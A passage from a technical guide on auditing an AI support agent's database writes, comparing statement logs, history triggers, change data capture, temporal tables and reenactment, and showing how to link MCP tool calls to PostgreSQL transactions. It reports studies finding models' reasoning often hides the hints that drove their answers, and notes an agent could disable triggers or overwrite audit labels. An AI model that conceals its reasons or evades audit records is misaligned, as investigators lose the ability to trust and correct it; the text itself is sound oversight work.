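The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a hint telling the model that it had gained unauthorised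 access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively.

Models can also give convincing reasons for contradictory answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. This pattern appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test and poorly on the other, so a single "faithfulness" score for a model would be misleading.

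Task difficulty also seems to matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps to work out (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. This suggests that stored reasoning is more useful for a long calculation than for t-88, since a model can choose `WHERE region = 'north'` without writing out any reasoning.

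All three experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier on short-answer questions, not agents writing to databases, so their percentages can't be applied to Dana's case. But the experiments are a good reason to store the reasoning as part of the model's output rather than in a field called "reason for change". If the text for m-204 read "all customers in the north region were affected", an investigator should treat it as a lead and look for the source of that claim in the input.

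People's explanations have a similar weakness, which flashdba's contrast omits. A clerk who changed a credit limit in March may honestly give a reason in June that played no part in the decision. But a regulator can at least question the clerk and hold them responsible for the answer.

### Why rerunning the prompt may give a different statement

If the harness had stored only the input to m-204, the shop could not reliably recover the output by sending the same input again. At most temperature settings, the model picks each word partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different SQL.

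Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, doesn't fully solve the problem. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

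Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He sent the same prompt to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. A company that runs its own model could make the same change, though the model would run more slowly. A customer of a commercial provider usually can't.

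The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time somebody investigates, and the customer records the agent looked up may have changed. The harness therefore has to store m-204's output when it arrives, along with the full input.

Rerunning the prompt can still help explain the output. If the model is still available, the investigator can send the stored input 100 times with the note about late deliveries and 100 times without it. If the model credits the whole region in 60 of the runs with the note and 3 of the runs without it, the note probably contributed to the mistake. This comparison is stronger evidence than the model's own explanation.

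## Recording which rows changed

The record for tool call t-88 contains the number 412 but doesn't identify the customers. To show that customer 5107 received 10 euros, the shop needs data on individual rows. It can log statements and work out the rows from them, write history rows with triggers, read changes from the transaction log, have the database keep old versions of each row, or recompute a statement's effect later. The methods differ most in awkward cases, such as a transaction that fails halfway or a command that empties a whole table.

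### Logging the statements

Statement auditing records the commands that a server runs. With pgAudit, an administrator can choose the classes of statement to log for each login. For the support agent's own role, the settings might be:

```
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log = 'write, ddl';
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET pgaudit.log_rows = on;
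```

The "write" class covers INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE (which empties a table) and COPY (which can load rows in bulk). The "ddl" class covers most commands that change the database's structure, for example by adding a column. With the last setting on, the log line for Dana's UPDATE would end in 412.

These settings depend on the role that logs in. If a connection pool logs in as `app_service` and then switches to `support_agent` with SET ROLE, the audit settings of `app_service` still apply. A team that configured auditing only for `support_agent` would log nothing.

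pgAudit can also log by table. The administrator grants an audit role rights on the customers table, and the extension logs the statements that need those rights. This produces a smaller log, but it leaves out TRUNCATE, so an agent could empty the table without leaving an audit entry. New tables also stay out of the log until somebody adds them.

Even a complete statement log can miss changed rows. The entry for a bulk load contains the COPY command but not the loaded data. Deletes can also cascade through a foreign key, which links rows in two tables, such as an order and its customer. If a cascade rule makes the database delete a customer's orders along with the customer, the log shows the DELETE on the customers table but usually not which orders were deleted.

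To set up SQL Server's audit feature, an administrator creates an audit with a destination for its records, adds a specification that lists the actions to log, and enables both. A new audit is disabled at first and records nothing, according to Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit (Database Engine)*. Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit Records* explains that the server splits text over 4,000 characters across several records, so long statements have to be reassembled. An agent that lists thousands of customer numbers in one UPDATE would exceed that limit.

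The SQL text stored in the audit log may also differ from what the agent sent. According to Quest's *How to analyze and read SQL Server audit information*, the text for an UPDATE shows neither the affected rows nor the new values. For Azure SQL, the cloud version of SQL Server, Microsoft lists an audit field for the number of affected rows.

Oracle's unified audit trail has more of the fields an investigator needs. *UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL* lists the transaction identifier, the SQL text, its parameters and a return code, which is zero if the action succeeded. As with a pgAudit line, a zero doesn't rule out a later rollback. Each record also has a system change number, which marks a point in the database's history. According to Oracle's *Unify Auditing*, an administrator can use this number to rerun a query against the data as it stood at that point.

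In Oracle's internal tests with a mixed transaction workload (Oracle, 2020), writing up to 360,000 audit records an hour added a mid-single-digit percentage of CPU load, and the overhead was still below 10% at 1.8 million an hour. The same document gives a performance impact of about 1% for "a few hundred" events per second. Since 360,000 an hour is only 100 per second, this is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless the 1% measures something other than CPU load. An agent that writes a few thousand times a day is far below these rates. According to pgAudit's documentation, which gives no overhead percentage, logging inserts into a large table can take many times the space of the data itself.

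### Writing history rows with triggers

A trigger can save the old and new versions of each row as the change happens. In PostgreSQL, the central command of such a trigger might look like this:

```
INSERT INTO customer_history
VALUES (clock_timestamp(), pg_current_xact_id(), session_user,
        TG_OP, to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW));
```

When Dana's UPDATE credits customer 5107, the trigger stores the time, transaction number, login, operation type, and the customer's row before and after the credit. It runs once for each of the 412 customers, and all the history rows it creates belong to transaction 90211. The credits and their history commit or roll back together, so this method keeps no record of failed attempts.

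An audit trigger should normally run with its owner's rights, because otherwise the agent needs permission to write to the history table and could add false entries. Inside a function that runs with its owner's rights, `current_user` returns the owner, so storing it would make every change appear to come from the same account. The trigger therefore records `session_user`. One of PostgreSQL's own examples stores `current_user`, which works in a simple trigger that runs without its owner's rights.

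Triggers also record cascaded changes if the second table has its own trigger. Whether they record bulk loads depends on the product. PostgreSQL runs row triggers during COPY, while SQL Server's BULK INSERT skips triggers unless the command enables them. TRUNCATE removes all rows without visiting them one by one, and according to Crunchy Data's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, PostgreSQL allows only statement-level triggers for it, which run once per command. Such a trigger can record the truncation, but it must copy the rows beforehand to preserve their contents.

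A table's owner can disable its triggers with one command. Applications often connect with the same account that created their tables, so an agent that inherited the `app_service` account might well be able to disable them.

The main drawback of triggers is that the user waits while the database writes a history row for every changed row. Microsoft says custom tracking with triggers often has a high overhead, but it gives no measurements and is recommending its own alternatives.

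### Reading the transaction log

Change data capture moves this work out of the user's transaction. Microsoft's *What is change data capture (CDC)?* describes how SQL Server does it:

1. An administrator enables the feature for the database and then for each table.
2. SQL Server creates a change table for each tracked table.
3. A transaction commits, and its changes are in the transaction log.
4. A capture job reads the log and copies the changes into the change tables. By default, it handles up to 1,000 transactions per pass and waits five seconds between passes.
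5. A cleanup job runs at 2 a.m. every day and deletes entries older than three days.

An insert or delete produces one row in the change table, and an update produces two, one with the old values and one with the new. Dana's 412 credits would therefore take up 824 rows, all with the same commit number. The default cleanup would have deleted all these rows by the time a customer complained a month later, so the shop has to export them before then or extend the retention period.

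SQL Server has a similarly named feature, change tracking, which would be a poor substitute. It would show that customer 5107's row had changed, but not her old balance.

Changes to a table's structure can leave gaps that are harder to notice. If a developer adds a `credit_reason` column to a tracked table, the capture job ignores the new column, so the change table looks complete but lacks it. According to Microsoft, the job does record the alteration in a separate history table, and an administrator can set up a second change table with the new structure. PostgreSQL's logical decoding doesn't report structural changes at all.

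SQL Server does not allow TRUNCATE on a tracked table. Dave (2009), in *SQL Server CDC and Truncate*, suggests either using DELETE instead or disabling capture, truncating the table and enabling capture again. Only DELETE is acceptable for an audit trail, because the other workaround removes the rows while capture is off. In PostgreSQL, the log stream can show that a table was truncated, but not which rows it contained, and Debezium skips these events by default.

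The transaction log contains changes made by cascades, so log-based capture records them if it covers the affected table. It also records bulk loads, but not rolled-back transactions.

Microsoft describes the impact on the system as low, without giving a figure. But SQL Server can't discard log entries that the capture job still has to read, so if the job stops, the log keeps growing and may fill the disk. Restoring a backup to another server can also destroy the record, because SQL Server by default disables capture and deletes its metadata. Someone who restores a copy for an investigation can prevent this with the KEEP_CDC option.

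### Keeping old versions in the database

A system-versioned temporal table keeps a history of changes to its rows. SQL Server, Db2 and MariaDB support such tables, and Oracle has a similar feature for querying past data. PostgreSQL 18 has no built-in equivalent.

In SQL Server, each row has a start time and an end time. When an UPDATE reaches customer 5107, the server copies her old row into a history table and fills in its end time. Anyone with access can then ask for her earlier balance:

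```
SELECT credit_eur
FROM customers FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF '2026-09-14 10:42:00'
WHERE id = 5107;
```

This query returns 0 with the time clause and 10 without it. Neither result contains the login or the statement. The 412 changed rows would share a start time, which suggests but doesn't prove that one transaction changed them.

SQL Server records the time of a change as the start of its transaction. If a transaction began at 10:42 and committed at 10:50, the history shows the change at 10:42, although other users may have seen the old balance until 10:50.

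Temporal queries also skip values that existed only inside a transaction. If an agent raised a balance from 0 to 100 and then lowered it to 10 before committing, a query for any past moment would return either 0 or 10. An investigator would need the statements the agent ran to explain how the balance reached 10.

SQL Server doesn't allow TRUNCATE on a temporal table, or direct edits to its history table, while versioning is on. But someone with full control of both tables can switch versioning off.

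### Recomputing the change from the SQL

An investigator who has the statements and the old data can calculate what each statement did. This method is called reenactment in *Reenactment for Read-Committed Snapshot Isolation* (Arab, Gawlick and colleagues, 2016) and *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (Niu, Arab and colleagues, 2017). It requires a searchable log of statements with their times and a way to query past states of the tables.

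An UPDATE takes one version of a table and produces another. If θ is its condition and A is the calculation in its SET clause, the result is:

new table = A(rows that satisfy θ) ∪ (rows that don't satisfy θ)

A SELECT query can calculate the result of a database change without changing any data. For a DELETE, the query returns only the rows that don't satisfy the DELETE's condition, and for an INSERT, it returns the old table's rows plus the new ones.

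Niu and colleagues illustrate this with a bank customer, Alice, who has 50 dollars in her checking account and 30 in savings. A developer, Bob, has written a withdrawal transaction that subtracts an amount from one account, then records an overdraft if the two balances total less than zero. Two withdrawals run at the same time, with T1 taking 70 dollars from checking and T2 taking 40 from savings.

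| Account | Before | After T1 commits | After T2 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 50 | -20 | -20 |
| Savings | 30 | 30 | -10 |

Alice is now 30 dollars overdrawn in total, but the overdraft table is empty. To find out why, Bob can reenact the transactions. Slightly rearranged, the query for the UPDATE in T1 is:

```
SELECT cust, typ,
  bal - CASE WHEN typ = 'Checking' AND cust = 'Alice'
             THEN 70 ELSE 0 END AS bal
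FROM account AS OF '2016-03-01'
```

AS OF retrieves the table as it was when the UPDATE ran. CASE then subtracts 70 from the one matching row and leaves the others unchanged, giving -20 for checking and 30 for savings. The overdraft check becomes another query that reads this result instead of the stored table. The total is 10, so T1 correctly records no overdraft.

Reenacting T2 reveals the error. T2 ran on a snapshot of the database taken before T1 committed, so it still read a checking balance of 50 dollars. It added -10 and 50, got 40, and recorded nothing. A list of row changes would show two ordinary withdrawals but not the outdated balance that T2 read.

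To show which statement produced which row version, the reenactment query can include a true-or-false column for each statement. For Dana's UPDATE, on a database that supports AS OF, it would look like this:

```
SELECT id,
  CASE WHEN region = 'north'
       THEN credit_eur + 10 ELSE credit_eur END AS credit_eur,
  region = 'north' AS changed_by_update
FROM customers AS OF '2026-09-14 10:42:07'
```

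The last column would be true for 412 customers, including 5107. If the transaction had contained three updates, the query would have three such columns, and an investigator could see which updates had affected her row. Niu and colleagues' debugger also lets users edit a past statement and see what would have happened. Replacing the region filter with the 37 customer numbers would show the result Dana wanted without changing the real balances.

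Arab and colleagues prove that reenactment gives the same result as the original transaction under "read committed", a common setting in which each statement sees everything committed before it started. Their proof assumes Oracle's version of this setting, in which a statement restarts after waiting for another transaction. PostgreSQL rechecks only the row it was waiting for, so the method would need adjusting to reproduce exactly what PostgreSQL does when transactions conflict.

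#### Cost and limits of reenactment

The overhead comes from continuously maintaining the statement log and the table history. Niu and colleagues measured it at 20% for write-only workloads and about 5% for mixed ones, using a commercial database they couldn't name for licensing reasons. Arab and colleagues report an overhead of about 133% or more for recording full provenance during each transaction. That figure doesn't apply to an ordinary audit trigger, which does less work.

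Reenactment itself takes time only when somebody investigates. In tests by Arab and colleagues, limiting the calculation to the rows the transaction had changed made it orders of magnitude faster. Without that filter, reenacting a transaction with 1,000 updates on a million-row table with a long history didn't finish within 1,000 seconds. Most of the test updates changed a single row, but increasing the number of rows per update from 10 to 10,000 little more than doubled the time with one filtering method and added 9% with another. Reenacting a transaction like Dana's, with one update that changed 412 rows, should therefore be manageable.

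The method works less well when the stored data doesn't determine a statement's result. Suppose the agent had tried to limit the credits to 37 customers like this:

```
UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM customers
             WHERE region = 'north' LIMIT 37);
```

The query doesn't specify an order, so the database may return any 37 customers in the region. Running the selection again later could return a different 37, and the reenactment would credit people who never received anything. Random numbers, the current time and calls to outside services cause the same problem unless the log contains the values they returned.

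Missing statements are another problem. The published rules cover inserts, updates and deletes, but not changes made by cascades or by other triggers. Niu and colleagues note that their debugger can handle the SQL inside a stored procedure but doesn't expose its procedural code. An investigator can catch some of these errors by comparing the recomputed rows with the table as it was just after the commit. If they differ, either the log is incomplete or the calculation doesn't match what the database did.

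Reenactment replays the SQL without calling the language model, so it avoids the variation that comes with rerunning a prompt. It can calculate the consequences of the model choosing `region = 'north'`, but it can't explain why the model made that choice.

### Comparing the methods

The table below describes typical behaviour, mainly in PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

| | Statement auditing | History triggers | Change data capture | Temporal tables | Reenactment |
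|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement text | Yes | Only if the trigger stores it | Usually not | No | From the statement log |
| Values before and after | No | Yes | Yes, though PostgreSQL may need a setting for old values | Yes, for committed versions | Recomputed |
| Rolled-back attempts | Usually | No | No | No | Possible in principle, from logged statements |
| Schema changes | Yes, if enabled | Need a separate trigger | SQL Server yes, PostgreSQL no | Not as events | From the statement log |
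| TRUNCATE | The command, if enabled | The command; rows only if copied first | SQL Server refuses it; PostgreSQL can report the command | SQL Server refuses it | Outside the published rules |
| Bulk loads | The command, not the rows | PostgreSQL yes, SQL Server on request | Yes | Yes, as new row versions | Needs the loaded data |
| Foreign-key cascades | Usually only the original statement | Yes, with a trigger on the affected table | Yes, if it covers the affected table | Yes, if the affected table is versioned | Outside the published rules |
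| Cost | Single-digit CPU percentage in Oracle's tests | An extra write per row; no figure found | "Low" according to Microsoft; no figure found | An extra write per update or delete; no separate figure found | About 5% for mixed and 20% for write-only workloads, plus query time |
| Who can switch it off | Superuser or audit administrator | Table owner or superuser | Server administrator; database owner for single tables | Anyone with full control of both tables | Anyone who can stop the log or the table history |

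Dana's shop uses PostgreSQL, so it could sensibly start with pgAudit on the agent's own login, plus change data capture with full old values. Together they would record the statement, the 412 customers and their old balances, and most failed attempts. The shop would have to accept a short delay before changes appear and make sure the capture process keeps running.

Triggers are a better choice for a few tables where a missing history row would be serious, such as customer balances. They make each write slower, but while they are enabled, a change can't commit without its history row. Showing failed attempts would still require a statement log.

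A company on SQL Server or Oracle could combine the built-in statement auditing and table history, which together provide most of what reenactment needs. This suits systems in which several agents change the same data at once, because a list of row changes leaves out causes like the outdated balance in Bob's example. A temporal table alone is enough when a customer only wants to know what her balance was last Tuesday.

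Restricting the agent's permissions can close some of the remaining gaps with less work than logging. A support agent doesn't need to own tables, disable triggers or run TRUNCATE, and if its login lacks those rights, the shop has fewer special cases to record. But even the best of these combinations would link customer 5107 only to a transaction and a statement, unless the harness or the MCP server also passes the identifier t-88 to the database.

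## Linking a model call to a database transaction

Customer 5107's new balance can be traced to the model call only if two programs pass along the identifier t-88. The harness creates t-88 when it finds a tool call in the output of m-204, and sends it to the MCP server with the SQL. The MCP server then has to attach it to the transaction that runs the UPDATE. t-88 is a correlation identifier, a value that appears in several logs so that their entries can be joined. This identifier replaces a guess based on matching times with what Wang and colleagues call an instrumented link.

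MCP has a place for the identifier. The model writes the "arguments" of a tool call, and the harness can add its own values in a separate field, `_meta`:

```
"params": {
  "name": "run_sql",
  "arguments": {"sql": "UPDATE customers SET ..."},
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-5e0c41d7a92b4f3c8d16e7ab90f2c354-9a3f07b1c6d8e245-01",
    "example.shop/tool-call": "t-88"
  }
}
```

The `traceparent` value follows a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Its second part identifies the whole trace, and its third part identifies the step that sent the request. An accepted Model Context Protocol proposal lets the `traceparent` key appear without the domain prefix that other keys need. The shop could use the `traceparent` value as its correlation identifier, but t-88 is easier to read in examples. Either value belongs in `_meta` because a model might make a mistake when copying it into the arguments.

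### Four ways into the database

The simplest way to attach t-88 is to add a comment to the statement. SQLCommenter, a format now maintained by OpenTelemetry, places it at the end:

```
UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10
WHERE region = 'north' /*tool_call='t-88'*/
```

The database ignores the comment when it runs the UPDATE, but the statement log and pgAudit store it with the rest of the SQL text. An example in OpenTelemetry's Python documentation shows a MySQL log in which the query comments match the identifiers in the trace. The comment doesn't reach the change events, because the transaction log normally contains data and not SQL text.

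OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client spans* advises against adding such comments by default. A different identifier on every call makes every statement's text unique, which can slow down Oracle, SQL Server and prepared statements in MySQL. OpenTelemetry's specification also forbids changing a statement that already contains a comment, so an UPDATE that the model began with `-- credit late deliveries` would reach the database without t-88.

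A session setting can take the identifier as far as the individual rows:

```
SELECT set_config('app.tool_call', 't-88', true);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *System Administration Functions*, the last argument limits the value to the current transaction. A history trigger can read the setting and store t-88 beside each of the 412 changes. The statement log won't contain t-88 unless the server also logs the command that sets it. If the log lines include `application_name`, the MCP server can also put t-88 in that setting so that it appears in the log.

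Splunk's *Connect trace context with database commands* describes an experimental equivalent for SQL Server. It attaches the `traceparent` to the connection and requires an extra round trip to the database.

The MCP server can also insert a row containing t-88 and the transaction number into a dedicated context table. The insert is part of transaction 90211, so change data capture delivers the row with the same transaction number as the 412 credits, provided that it is set up to capture the context table. This method doesn't need a trigger on the customers table.

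PostgreSQL offers one more option, a short message in the transaction log itself:

```
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'agent', 't-88');
```

The prefix "agent" lets programs that read the log recognise the message. With `true`, the message is part of the transaction. It arrives between the transaction's begin and commit entries, according to the documentation of Replicant, a library for reading PostgreSQL's log. With `false`, PostgreSQL writes the message at once, and a later rollback doesn't remove it. The message arrives alone, usually without a transaction number in PostgreSQL's format, so the MCP server has to put 90211 in the text. Log readers have to request either kind of message.

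| Carrier | Statement log | Trigger's history table | Change events | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Yes | Only if the trigger reads the SQL text | No | The log line remains |
| Transaction-local setting | Only through `application_name`, or if the server logs the command | Yes, on every row | Only as part of captured history rows | Gone with the history rows |
| Context row | The INSERT, if the server logs it | Joins on the transaction number | Yes, as an event of its own | Gone |
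| Log message | The function call, if the server logs it | No | Yes, if the reader requests messages | Remains only if written with `false` |

### From m-204 to 412 rows and back

Suppose the shop uses a setting and a context row together, and adds a comment for the statement log. The context rows go into this table:

```
CREATE TABLE tool_call_tx (
  tool_call text,
  step      int,
  tx        xid8,
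  PRIMARY KEY (tool_call, step)
);
```

The "step" column numbers the transactions within one tool call, and `xid8` is PostgreSQL's type for full transaction numbers. The history trigger from the previous section also needs a new column, `tool_call`, which it fills with this expression:

```
nullif(current_setting('app.tool_call', true), '')
```

Here, `true` makes PostgreSQL return null instead of an error if nobody has set the label on this connection. After a transaction-local label expires, PostgreSQL may return an empty string, which `nullif` turns into null.

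For Dana's request, the MCP server sends:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tool_call', 't-88', true);
INSERT INTO tool_call_tx
VALUES ('t-88', 1, pg_current_xact_id());

UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10
WHERE region = 'north' /*tool_call='t-88'*/;
COMMIT;
```

The model generates only the UPDATE, and the server adds the comment to it. Calling `pg_current_xact_id()` returns 90211 and forces PostgreSQL to assign that transaction ID before the UPDATE starts, so pgAudit's log line can show 90211 instead of the 0 it might otherwise show.

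The harness has its own record that m-204 produced t-88. If the shop loads that record into a table called `tool_calls`, an investigator can start with the model call and find the rows:

```
SELECT c.model_call, c.tool_call, h.tx,
       h.new_row->>'id'         AS customer,
       h.old_row->>'credit_eur' AS old_credit,
       h.new_row->>'credit_eur' AS new_credit
FROM tool_calls c
JOIN tool_call_tx x     ON x.tool_call = c.tool_call
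JOIN customer_history h ON h.tx = x.tx
WHERE c.model_call = 'm-204';
```

The query returns 412 rows. The one for customer 5107 is:

| model_call | tool_call | tx | customer | old_credit | new_credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-204 | t-88 | 90211 | 5107 | 0 | 10 |

When a customer complains, the investigator has the row and needs the call, so the query runs the other way:

```
SELECT h.changed_at, h.tx, c.tool_call, c.model_call, c.run
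FROM customer_history h
LEFT JOIN tool_call_tx x ON x.tx = h.tx
LEFT JOIN tool_calls c   ON c.tool_call = x.tool_call
WHERE coalesce(h.new_row, h.old_row)->>'id' = '5107'
ORDER BY h.changed_at DESC;
```

The result might be:

| changed_at | tx | tool_call | model_call | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-09-30 02:00:11 | 97840 | | | |
| 2026-09-14 10:42:07 | 90211 | t-88 | m-204 | r-17 |

The LEFT JOIN keeps changes that have no link to a tool call, such as the one on 30 September. An inner join would drop that row, and the investigator might conclude that the agent had made every change to this customer. The `coalesce` function makes the query include deletions, which have no new row.

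A team that uses change data capture instead of triggers can load the change events into a table and join them on the transaction number in the same way.

The agent's login needs permission to insert rows into `tool_call_tx`, but not to change or delete existing rows. An agent that can send any SQL could still overwrite the setting, just as it could overwrite Dana's name. If the context row contained t-88 and the history rows contained something else, the investigator would know one of them was wrong.

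### When the link breaks

There is little evidence on how often such links fail in practice. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain of provenance. But several failures are predictable from the way databases handle connections and transactions.

If the MCP server passes `false` to `set_config`, the label t-88 can stay on a pooled connection, just as Dana's name could. If the billing job then uses that connection, the trigger will label its changes t-88 too. These mislabeled changes are easy to find because their transaction has no row in `tool_call_tx`. Passing `true` prevents the problem, and a pool that runs `DISCARD ALL` on each returned connection removes labels left by other code.

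The opposite mistake is to set a transaction-local label without opening a transaction first. PostgreSQL then treats the `set_config` command as its own transaction, so the label expires before the UPDATE runs and the history rows have no label. Sending BEGIN before `set_config` prevents this.

One tool call may need several transactions, for example to change customers in batches. The "step" column allows for this, and the query from m-204 will return the rows from every batch. A COMMIT inside the model's own SQL is a bigger problem, because anything after it runs without the setting or a context row and leaves unlabelled changes under the agent's login. An MCP server can avoid this by accepting one statement at a time and rejecting commands that begin or end a transaction.

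A harness might also keep one transaction open across several tool calls. Suppose that t-89 changes three more customers in transaction 90211. A join on the transaction number alone would attribute all 415 changes to each call. To separate them, the MCP server has to set the label again before each call, and the query needs an extra condition:

```
JOIN customer_history h ON h.tx = x.tx
                       AND h.tool_call = x.tool_call
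```

A log message before each call has the same effect in the change events, because a reader receives a transaction's messages and row changes in order.

Retries can harm customers as well as the record. If the connection drops during the commit, the MCP server may run the whole transaction again even though the database has already credited all 412 customers. Without protection against duplicate runs, customer 5107 would have 20 euros, and t-88 would be linked to two transactions crediting the same 412 customers.

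The primary key of `tool_call_tx` prevents a retry from applying the same UPDATE twice. The second attempt tries to insert t-88, step 1, which already exists, so PostgreSQL reports an error and applies none of the second UPDATE. If the first attempt is still running, the INSERT waits for it to finish. The server can also pass transaction ID 90211 to `pg_xact_status`, which reports whether a recent transaction committed, and use the result to replace an "unknown" outcome in the audit record.

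The key doesn't help if the harness tells the model that the call failed and the model requests the same change again. The harness would give that request a new identifier, t-89, and the database would accept it. The harness therefore has to find out what happened to t-88 before it calls the model again.

A rollback removes the context row and the history rows, and log readers never receive the transactional message. If the UPDATE violates a limit on balances, for example, the harness has a record of t-88 but none of these tables does. A request that never reached the database would look the same. The statement log can usually settle this, because it keeps the UPDATE and its comment. The MCP server can also begin each transaction with a message that survives a rollback:

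```
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(
  false, 'agent',
  format('t-88 %s', pg_current_xact_id()), true);
```

The final `true` makes PostgreSQL write the message to disk immediately, which it doesn't do by default. Once transaction 90211 has ended, a reader that finds this message but no commit for the transaction can conclude that the attempt failed.

Transaction numbers in PostgreSQL's log stream eventually repeat. PostgreSQL's function returns a 64-bit number, but the stream contains a 32-bit version, which starts again after about 4.3 billion transactions, or about 16 months at 100 writing transactions per second. The next transaction to appear as 90211 in the stream would have the full number 4,295,057,507. An investigator who joined that transaction's change events to `tool_call_tx` would wrongly match them to Dana's request. Comparing commit times as well would expose the error.

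Restoring a backup can cause the same confusion within hours. If the shop restores the database to its state at 10:00 that morning, PostgreSQL reuses the transaction numbers it assigned after 10:00, and an unrelated transaction becomes 90211. An audit store outside the database would then contain two transactions numbered 90211. The shop can tell them apart by storing a label with each number and changing the label after a restore, for example from `shop-1` to `shop-2`.

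Finally, any program along the way may drop the identifier. In the architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz, no central component matches up the records, so the links depend on every participant using the same identifiers. For example, Prisma, a toolkit for accessing databases from JavaScript and TypeScript programs, can add a `traceparent` comment, but only when tracing is on and the current step is in the sample (Prisma, *SQL comments*). If a shop sampled 10% of its traces, about 90% of its statements would have no link.

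The identifier can also be lost when a change is made in a second database. PostgreSQL lets one server update a table on another through a "foreign table", but the first server generates new SQL for the second and doesn't pass on the comment or the custom setting.

For its most important tables, the shop can make the identifier compulsory. If the agent has its own login, the history trigger can begin like this:

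```
IF session_user = 'support_agent'
   AND nullif(current_setting('app.tool_call', true), '') IS NULL
THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'missing tool call identifier';
END IF;
```

The agent then can't change those tables while the link is broken. This is inconvenient, but somebody will notice the fault the same day rather than months later during an investigation.

### What current tools pass on by default

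*Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, a change to one of the MCP software development kits, dates MCP's trace convention to the specification release of 28 July 2026. The convention standardises the key names but doesn't require servers to use them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) kits handle trace keys differently. According to MCP's *Server Context*, the Ruby kit guarantees that the keys arrive unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. Kludex (2026) proposed that the Python kit add the `traceparent` to outgoing requests automatically but record tracing data only if the user sets up OpenTelemetry. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 1 of the Python package needs patches to pick up the trace on the server side, while version 2 passes it on automatically. Langfuse, a tracing product,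 warns that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default.

Even when all of this works, the identifier reaches only the MCP server. The server still has to pass it to the database, and most tools with available documentation don't do this.

Google's remote MCP server for Cloud SQL, its managed database service, can add comments to SQL statements. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL release notes*, it does this only if the caller sets `sql_commenter_enabled` to true. The comments identify the tool, the server, the user and the MCP client. That would help an investigator tell Dana's agent from another user's, but none of the listed tags identifies a single call. If the agent ran the same UPDATE twice, the two comments would presumably be identical. Google Cloud also leaves the data access logs for its remote MCP servers off by default because they can be very large.

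Google also publishes an open-source server, MCP Toolbox for Databases. Its changelog lists an application name for PostgreSQL connections from version 0.16.0, released in September 2025. The name can show which program opened a connection, but not which tool call used it. In March 2026, an outside contributor, tanujbolisetty, proposed adding the tool's name, the agent and the `traceparent` to every query, using job labels for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and comments for other databases. This would give the statement log a usable link to the model call, but the change events would still lack one.

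Oracle's MCP server for its SQLcl command-line tool records the most without any setup. It logs every request in a database table, `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG`, according to Oracle's *Monitoring the SQLcl MCP Server*. The sample rows include the client (Claude), the model (claude-sonnet-4), the tool and the SQL. The server also adds a comment to the model's queries. According to Oracle's user guide, it stores the client in the session's "module" field and the model in its "action" field. Slides from Oracle (2026) instead show the model in "module" and the tool in "action", so a monitoring query that reads these fields may need changing after an upgrade.

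This log would show that the agent had sent the UPDATE. But the columns in Oracle's sample query include neither a transaction number nor an identifier from the harness, so an investigator would still have to match the statement to its row changes by text and time. Oracle also recommends deleting old entries regularly and gives a limit of 1,000 records as an example. At 100 requests a day, the log would go back only ten days. To create a link that investigators can check, Oracle recommends in its blog tagging the session with `DBMS_APPLICATION_INFO` before running anything.

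Dana's shop runs its own MCP server, so it can add the label and the context row in a few lines of code. A company that uses somebody else's server may be unable to change how it opens transactions. If the database is PostgreSQL and the tool accepts any SQL, the harness can still combine the context row with the model's UPDATE in a single statement:

```
WITH link AS (
  INSERT INTO tool_call_tx
  VALUES ('t-88', 1, pg_current_xact_id())
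)
UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10
WHERE region = 'north';
```

PostgreSQL applies both parts or neither, so the row for t-88 has the same transaction number as the 412 credits. The harness has to parse the model's SQL to do this safely, because the statement may already begin with a WITH clause.

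## Telling an agent's change from a person's or a pipeline's

The identifier t-88 links one of the two changes to customer 5107's row to a tool call. The other change, made at 2 a.m. on 30 September, has no linked tool call, and the hour suggests that it came from the shop's nightly billing job. But an agent could have written the latest version of that job, or scheduled its own job for the same time. An employee working late could also have pasted in SQL from a chatbot. In each case, the change would have no linked tool call because no agent sent the statement through the MCP server.

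"Was it AI?" is a poor question to ask about such changes because it mixes up three others:

- Who composed the statement?
- Who authorised it?
- Which process executed it?

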